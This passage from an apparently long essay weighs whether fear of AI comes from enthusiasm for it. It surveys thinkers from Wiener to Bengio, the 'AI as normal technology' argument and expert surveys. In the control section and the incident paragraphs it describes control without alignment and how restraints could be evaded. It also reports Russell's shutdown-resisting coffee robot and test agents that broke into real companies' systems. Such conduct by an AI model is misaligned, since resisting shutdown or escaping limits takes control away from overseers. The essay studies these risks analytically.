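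People who agree that AI is powerful and will become more so can still disagree about an important question, which is whether safeguards will work. Not everyone who warns about AI thinks it is inevitable. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt its development, which would be pointless if it couldn't be stopped.

Hanna added that boosters and doomers are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. She said its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. The circles do overlap, but Kokotajlo had broken with one of them.

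Bender and Hanna write that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that belief and money reinforce each other. An investor who presents a risky bet on AI as a duty to future generations may be sincere and still get rich from it. If so, nobody can neatly separate warnings motivated by belief from those motivated by greed.

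Their argument depends on a low opinion of the technology. They call language models "spicy autocomplete", among other things. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blogger's reply to the book, objects that their picture fits the AI systems of 2020 and that they have hardly updated it since. The objection is serious now that models write most of the code at the leading AI developers. If AI is becoming very capable, people can agree that it is without sharing a creed, because they have seen the same evidence.

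Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, instead asks in *More Everything Forever* (2025) whether the futures that technology executives promise are possible. Kirkus Reviews quotes his case against a self-sustaining settlement on Mars, where the radiation is too strong, the gravity too weak and the soil poisonous. He blames groupthink for the lack of scepticism and calls the shared belief "the ideology of technological salvation". In his review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

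In notes titled *More Everything Forever*, an effective altruist called Becker's book the "now familiar leftist critique" of the movement. That labels Becker's argument without answering it. Checking what is physically possible is a better test of a belief than tracing where it came from. But a city on Mars and a dangerous AI are separate predictions, and the second can be right even if the first is absurd. Becker later reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which Karpf praises in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. A useful idiot sincerely believes something that serves somebody else, so the headline combines the charge of faith with the charge of salesmanship.

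### The community around AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how such beliefs spread. They describe the people who work on extreme risks from AI as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

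They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks from AI. The student gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. By then, most of the people the student trusts on the subject may have learned about it from one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that Karnofsky worried about an echo chamber among his advisers. The notes to a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, describe the community more harshly, as propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

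Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped the community grow by paying for many of its organisations and projects in 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The fund had also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. Sects do not usually pay people to challenge their beliefs, although the fund would have had a large say in whether the challenges had succeeded.

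Transformer, an outlet that takes the risks seriously, published a milder criticism. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and in doing so shed academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". One of those strengths is having to persuade people who don't already share your assumptions.

Plenty of other fields have their own forums, careers advice and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues explain how a belief survives once a community holds it, and their explanation would apply equally to true and false beliefs. We have to look at the first people who felt alarmed to find out whether enthusiasm produced their alarm.

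### Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he warned that as machines grew more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Wiener credited this fear to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, but he added an explanation of how it might come true. A machine that learns can develop strategies its designers did not foresee, and can act too fast for them to step in. If they have given it the wrong rules for winning a war game, it may win on points while sacrificing the country it was supposed to defend, the same kind of failure as that of Clark's boat 56 years later.

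Wiener expected machines to become formidable, but he was no utopian. In 1947 he publicly refused to share his work with missile builders, and in 1949 he warned the leader of the American car workers' union that automatic factories would put its members out of work. He also worked outside the new field of AI. According to Bender and Hanna, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College partly to exclude Wiener, because of personal differences rather than his warnings. Bristow and colleagues trace the roots of today's alignment research to mid-century problems in control theory. The worry about control is therefore decades older than most of the movements in the TESCREAL bundle.

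I. J. Good better fits the claim that warnings come from belief in the technology. He had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, and in 1965 he published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

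The paper combines hope with caution. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000, and his opening sentence said that humanity's survival depended on building it early. The condition about control takes up half a sentence. But in a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought competition between countries would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. In his case, real alarm came only after he had lost hope in ultraintelligence, though he still expected it.

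Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. It understood nothing, and he was dismayed at how readily people believed that it did. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* granted that he could see no limit in principle to machine intelligence, but argued that some decisions call for human wisdom and compassion, so nobody should give them to a computer.

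Weizenbaum is often cited, rightly, as proof that people can be alarmed about AI without believing the hype. But he feared that people would trust machines too much, whatever the machines could do. Bender and Hanna say they are trying to do the same thing he did, and they warn about present harms while dismissing talk of extinction. Weizenbaum's example therefore does little to explain why other people fear losing control of a superintelligence. Wiener is the better counterexample, because he had that fear without sharing the enthusiasm for the technology.

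### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky best fits the story of a believer in the technology who came to warn of its dangers. He was active among the Extropians. In "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he wrote in 1996 at 17, he raged against a death rate of 150,000 people a day and looked to superintelligence to end it. Andreessen made much the same argument 27 years later. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

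He described his old reasoning in autobiographical essays on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He had assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would work out what was truly right and then do it. He therefore saw no need for separate work on safety and thought every delay let people die for nothing. He gave up this assumption when he tried to explain how a machine would come to have good aims. By 2001, when he published a long proposal for "Friendly AI", he had begun to work on the problem but still thought it fairly manageable. Over the next few years he concluded that a mind can be brilliant at pursuing any goal, including one incompatible with human survival. By 2008 he thought that his younger self could have destroyed the world if he had succeeded.

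Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and expectation both came years before his alarm, which matches the order of events in Torres's account but not the cause. According to Truthdig, believers began to worry as AGI drew near. Yudkowsky began to worry when nobody was close to building it, because he changed his view of whether intelligence makes a mind good. His enthusiasm explains why he was thinking about superintelligence as a teenager, but not why he came to fear it, since he was at least as enthusiastic when he saw no danger.

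Torres's claim about how much Yudkowsky thinks is at stake is better supported. In 2023, someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He would not have set that limit if he cared only about people now alive.

### How the AI laboratories began

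In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Farrell writes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, but Altman wrote only that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the peace prize for this. Altman may have been teasing a man who wanted him to stop developing AGI, but earlier evidence supports much of what he said.

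DeepMind's founders met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Truthdig names another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him of the danger of AI. In an interview published on LessWrong in 2011, years before DeepMind had a product to advertise, co-founder Shane Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

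Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email that became public in their later lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They announced OpenAI in December.

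Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI in what they considered a safer way. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Bankman-Fried led the next, which raised $580 million. All three companies therefore owe a good deal to people who feared the technology and to the communities that Gebru and Torres describe.

In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres concludes that the race to AGI "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The record supports the weaker claim that utopia was one motive among others. In his email, Altman gives a reason to build AI that doesn't depend on utopia, which is that a rival is working on it. But he also writes of a future in which humanity flourishes beyond anything we can imagine, so he had both motives, and his statements don't show which mattered more. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres accept that many people working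 on AGI don't share the TESCREAL ideologies.

People who shared these beliefs also made different decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* presents this as a clash between two schools of thought about the danger, with several board members believing AI could destroy humanity.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades trying to make neural networks succeed, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for that work. In December 2012 Hinton and two students auctioned a company that had no product, only a paper showing how well their method worked, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Neither Hinton nor Bengio became alarmed until 2023, after decades of enthusiasm, which suggests that enthusiasm alone did not cause their alarm.

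Hinton had been pessimistic about AI before then. Raffi Khatchadourian reported in The New Yorker that at a meeting in 2015, Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he went on with the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". But he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. That same week he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. One reason he gave was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which human brains cannot do. He had long doubted that people would use AI well, and he began to campaign publicly because he now expected smarter-than-human AI sooner.

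Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and in May he published an essay on how rogue AIs might arise. In August he wrote on his blog that he used to expect human-level AI in decades to centuries, but that after seeing ChatGPT he had changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He has also said that he had looked away from the danger because of an unconscious wish to see his own work in a good light, so if he is right about himself, his enthusiasm held back his concern.

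Both men explained their changes of mind afterwards, and people tend to make such accounts tidier than the events were. Hinton's old estimate is on record from 2015. Bengio gave his explanation months after his first public warnings, so the order of events in his case depends more on his word.

Gebru read the same events differently. That May she tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, because he was writing about rogue AI and citing people like Bostrom, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). He had certainly learned some of his arguments from that community. But if someone counts as a member for reading Bostrom after becoming worried, the ideology cannot have caused the worry. And if people count as believers because they give warnings, every warning comes from a believer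 by definition.

### Which came first

| Person | Wanted powerful AI before the alarm? | Expected it before the alarm? | What changed or prompted the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Little sign of it | Yes, without a date | Machines that learn and act too fast for people to correct |
| Good | Yes | Yes, probably before 2000 | Competition between countries, by his own account in 1998 |
| Weizenbaum | No | No | People's trust in ELIZA |
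| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | He stopped believing that intelligence brings goodness |
| Hinton | Wanted his research to succeed | Only in the distant future, until 2023 | A much earlier date |
| Bengio | Wanted his research to succeed | Only in the distant future, until 2023 | A much earlier date |

Everyone discussed here who feared losing control of AI expected it to become very capable, which is unsurprising because people ordinarily fear the dangers they foresee. Fear was much less closely tied to enthusiasm for the technology. Wiener was afraid without being enthusiastic, Good was most afraid when he was no longer hopeful, and Hinton and Bengio promoted neural networks for most of their careers without warning of the danger.

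People can also expect transformative AI and be enthusiastic about it without becoming alarmed. Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and he hopes intelligence will spread through the universe, yet he has remained largely optimistic. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, fits the TESCREAL label as well as anyone. In 2010 he published an essay explaining why he didn't accept what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that AGI would probably destroy humanity unless its makers could prove it safe.

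Critics can still say that people studied the risks of superintelligence because they were enthusiastic about it. For years, few people besides those who longed for it spent much time on how it might go wrong, and these enthusiasts chose the examples, founded the institutes and taught the next generation. Someone who found the whole idea silly had no reason to write a book about its dangers or to check the arguments of those who did. This selection would leave mistakes uncorrected even if everyone involved reasoned honestly. It would also explain why the early warnings came from such an unusual group if the warnings were right.

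## The argument that AI will change the world slowly, and what it leaves to worry about

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists known for exposing AI products that didn't work, have studied the arguments about superintelligence without wanting it to arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their alternative view, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". That meets the usual definition of transformative AI, although readers often take the 2025 essay to be sceptical about AI. He and Kapoor disagree with Amodei and Hubinger about how fast the change will come and whether AI could escape human control. Bender and Hanna are much more sceptical, because they have a low opinion of the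 technology itself.

### Why a better model doesn't quickly change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often conflate. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the process by which people and organisations change how they work to use the products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and faster invention does little to speed up adoption. Even if an AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, the clinical trial still takes years. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

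People who expect AI to change the world slowly take electricity as their model. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories in 1900, almost two decades after Edison opened his first power stations. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factories were laid out around a single steam engine, and owners had to rebuild them to get the full benefit of electric motors.

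In September 2025 the two published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with examples from AI itself. A product can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly and still change very little about how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

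The guide also compares what Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted in 2021 with what happened. He was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that capabilities are easier to predict than their consequences. One person's record can't establish that, and Kokotajlo's accuracy about the technology also gives them a reason to take his capability forecasts seriously.

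News about AI models hardly affects the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept their view, because they never said that capabilities would stall. Their position is consistent, but it has the awkward result that less evidence could prove them wrong. Adoption figures could still do so, as could the failure of either of two predictions in their essay, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

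*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow adoption. The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI is being adopted now. When a survey found that most doctors used AI, the AI Futures Project saw rapid uptake in a risky profession, while Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the figure included software that types up dictated notes.

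### Control without a matching mind

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is about jobs and growth, and it doesn't establish that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument for safety, and they say a reader can accept either argument without the other.

People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody could restrain a system much cleverer than its makers, so its makers must give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can limit what a system can do, whatever its aims. Suppose a company lets an AI pay its bills but blocks any payment above £10,000 until a manager approves it. That limit works even if the AI is dishonest and cleverer than the manager. Computer security offers many such methods, including monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI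 without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They also think the idea of superintelligence is confused, because people owe their abilities to their tools as much as to their brains. The fair comparison, in their view, is between an AI and people who have AI to help them. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are harsher in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calling it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate.

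The payment limit shows where the argument is vulnerable. The block is software, and AI models have become very good at finding holes in software. After a year without a mistake, the manager might sign whatever the AI recommends. A competitor might drop the limit because waiting for signatures costs money. None of this makes control impossible, but the restraints have to withstand pressure from both the AI and the people who find them inconvenient.

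In September 2026, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Kapoor and Narayanan offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Some of the break-ins began with ordinary mistakes, such as a test environment wrongly connected to the internet, which supports their view that control doesn't have to wait for a scientific breakthrough. But the break-ins are hard to reconcile with the claim that control isn't particularly hard, because the companies that failed to control these models know more about them than anyone else does.

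### Resilience instead of restriction

If most of the harm happens when people use AI, then hospitals, banks and governments can defend against it, not just AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *resilience*, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means trying to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands.

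The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) makes the case against AI nonproliferation most fully. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban would delay the spread of AI by only a few months unless the government kept tightening it. The paper warns that this tightening could end with officials deciding what researchers may publish.

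Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software strange inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found weaknesses at a superhuman rate for years, and anyone can download one. They have helped attackers, but they have also helped the people who write and maintain software, who can examine their own systems more closely than an outsider can. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would place the defences at later steps in an attack. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers.

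The two were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal. By their account, he accepted that AI was normal in its effect on jobs, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. They answered that such measures act on predicted harm and punish toolmakers for what criminals do. They would demand an especially strong justification if a president also imposed the measures without Congress. Amodei's proposal for binding tests would also act on predicted harm and punish toolmakers for what criminals do, but he wants Congress to pass it as a law.

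Resilience fits badly with the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. The defenders are schools, hospitals, power companies and small government offices, the kind of organisation they expect to take years to adopt anything. They admit that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process" of changing an organisation. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out to attack a hospital that won't install its defences for years. Slow adoption therefore makes cyberattacks more dangerous, and it makes the few months of delay that restrictions could provide somewhat useful. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that early access for defenders can help, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience requires.

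Resilience is a sensible policy for disasters that leave survivors, but no one can recover from extinction, so for that risk its supporters have to rely on the argument about control. They can fairly answer that drastic measures would themselves do great harm if AI turned out to be controllable. Their objection to those measures doesn't extend to laws about misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend each other's work.

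### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence but doesn't think language models will get them there. In lectures in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Models that check their work can produce long, correct answers, and by 2026 they were producing long mathematical proofs.

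*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out LeCun's alternative, a system with a *world model* that predicts the results of each possible action. A separate component scores those results, and the system picks the actions that score best. Designers would fix part of the scoring permanently, and LeCun thinks they could build safety into that part, for instance by giving a very bad score to any plan that injures a person. In October 2024 he said that getting all this to work would take years, if not a decade. He later left Meta to found a company that builds such systems, so he too has a commercial interest.

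Since at least 2019 LeCun has argued, much as Andreessen did later, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that year that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that only incompetent engineers would build such a machine without safeguards, and that they could add new ones whenever it misbehaved. Engineers made jet engines safe this way, but the method works only as long as the early failures are small and the machine doesn't resist correction. Russell's example was meant to show why a machine would resist. Competence doesn't rule out design mistakes either, since competent people wrote the score that led the boat to circle.

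Gary Marcus doubts current methods as much as LeCun does, and his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022) argued that neural networks needed help from explicit rules and logic. The two disagree about policy, though. LeCun would regulate products but leave research alone. Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI should pass a safety review before wide release, as medicines do, and that an agency should be able to recall it afterwards. He wanted this partly because the models were so unreliable, whereas Amodei asked for something similar three years later because he thought they were becoming so powerful.

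Marcus's scepticism and concern can appear in the same dispute. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of secret "AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) sided with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's language but also said that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must contain their tests much better.

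How much someone expects from current AI is a poor guide to whether they want governments to act. LeCun expects human-level AI but worries little about losing control of it. Marcus has doubted the methods behind today's AI, yet he wants stricter rules than many enthusiasts do.

### "No transformation, so no catastrophe"

Many people nevertheless reason that if AI won't transform the world, it can't cause a catastrophe. The inference is invalid as it stands, because an event can have more than one cause. Written out in full, the risk has two parts:

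P(catastrophe) = P(transformative AI) × P(catastrophe if it arrives) + P(no transformative AI) × P(catastrophe without it)

Suppose a sceptic thinks transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving by some date and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. If lesser AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the other 95% of cases, it adds another 0.475 points. Persuading the sceptic that transformative AI is impossible would then only halve the total risk, from about 1% to 0.5%.

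These numbers are invented, and the second part depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. An AI too weak to transform the world would struggle to end humanity, and the most likely way it could contribute is probably through an engineered pathogen. The inference is therefore nearly right in practice for existential catastrophe, but it fails badly for disasters that kill thousands or millions of people.

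| Danger | Does it depend on transformative AI? | What slow adoption does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | Almost entirely | Gives people time, unless it happens inside an AI company |
| Biological attack | No, but more capable AI makes it worse | Little, since a small group can act alone |
| Cyberattack | No | Makes it worse when defenders lag behind attackers |
| Surveillance | No | Little, since a government can order its police to adopt a system |
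| Errors in war | No | Delays them, though armies in wartime adopt things quickly |

Much simpler machines have already contributed to oppressive surveillance and deadly military errors. Human Rights Watch, in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang used to decide whom to investigate, and found that it flagged people for using too much electricity. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after the battery's computer classified the jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether the classification was right.

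Loss of control is different because it can happen before AI has changed the economy. It requires only a system that people try to stop and can't. Technology companies adopt AI faster than hospitals do, and an AI company adopts its own models fastest of all. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Figures for the average business are therefore a poor guide to what could happen inside an AI company.

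Narayanan and Kapoor expect a transformation, so they don't make the faulty inference themselves. But readers can easily mistake "slowly" for "never". If AI takes forty years to remake the world instead of five, people have longer to prepare, and the yearly risk may fall, but the same powerful systems still arrive. When asked what comes after the advanced AI they describe, they say they don't know, and that planners in the first industrial revolution couldn't have prepared for computers either. That answer is honest, but it means their reassurance extends only as far as the AI they describe.

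### What 2026 did to the argument

The belief that AI was about to stall has held up worst. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

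Marcus's forecast of a "wall" has failed. LeCun could still be right that other methods will go further, but his error formula doesn't describe what language models can do. Marcus has a partial defence, because current systems run programs and use proof checkers, which makes them closer to the mixture of neural networks and logic he favours than the models of 2022 were.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up better, though not fully. They wrote that AI would far surpass people, as it does in chess, at "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks". Mathematical research now looks like one of those few, and it is a far more general skill than chess.

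Their prediction about forecasting has narrowly survived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with people who were no longer taking part.

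A live contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. AI had therefore caught up without clearly overtaking them, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but the gap closed so quickly that the result gives little assurance their prediction will hold in 2027. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to check, since a proper experiment would require persuading people to harm themselves.

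Slow adoption is the best-supported claim. A quarter of US businesses use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Businesses are still adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors if occasional chatbot use counts as adoption, though Narayanan and Kapoor would say it doesn't.

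In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found one reason for the lag. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and keep what works, because a proof is either right or wrong, but nobody has a quick test for whether a report has found the important point.

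That difference matters most for recursive self-improvement, the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed. They wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it, but that their whole thesis would more likely be wrong if someone did. Since then the evaluation group METR has estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, and METR called the estimate very uncertain. Even so, it no longer looks safe to assume that researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

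In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation that will measure, among other things, progress towards self-improvement. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat regularly as models improve, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. Their remaining argument for slow change is that an AI can't get past external limits, such as clinical trials, laws and the habits of organisations, by redesigning itself. Those limits would slow a self-improving AI's effect on medicine or employment much more than they would slow a cyberattack.

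## Whether people who expect more from AI worry more about it

LeCun and Marcus show that people who expect more from AI don't always worry more about it, but two examples can't show how often this happens. To find out, researchers have asked large numbers of people both when AI will match humans and how likely it is to end in disaster. Few of the published results show how individuals' answers to the two questions are related.

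AI has changed so quickly that the forecast dates and probabilities in surveys from before 2025 can't be taken as current opinion. The surveys are still useful here because the connection between expecting more from AI and worrying about it probably changes more slowly than the expectations and worries themselves.

### Among people who work on the risk

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed attendees in February 2026. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance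 of existing was 2033, and nobody gave a year later than 2045.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the connection was weak. The correlation between the expected year and the risk estimate was −0.25, which means that about 6% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other. The sample had only 59 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no connection at all.

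The result doesn't tell us much about people outside AI safety, because those who think AGI is centuries away rarely work in the field. Height matters a great deal for getting into a professional basketball team, but it may do little to predict which players on the team score the most points. Similarly, expecting AGI soon could bring people into AI safety but explain little about which of them worry most.

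People who give the same percentage can also fear different outcomes. One person at the summit put the chance of human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if AI systems ran the world according to human preferences.

Expectations had a clearer effect on how much people wanted to spend. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on reducing the danger that AI itself seizes control, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. People agreed more about the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted to spend more on reducing it.

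### Expecting powerful AI and wanting it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a more varied group of 111 people, most of them academics. The fieldwork seems to date from 2024. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings:

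| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

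Safety researchers expected the most from current methods and worried the most. People in industry expected slightly less than academics did and were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. Comparing the groups suggests that those who expect more from AI also worry more about it.

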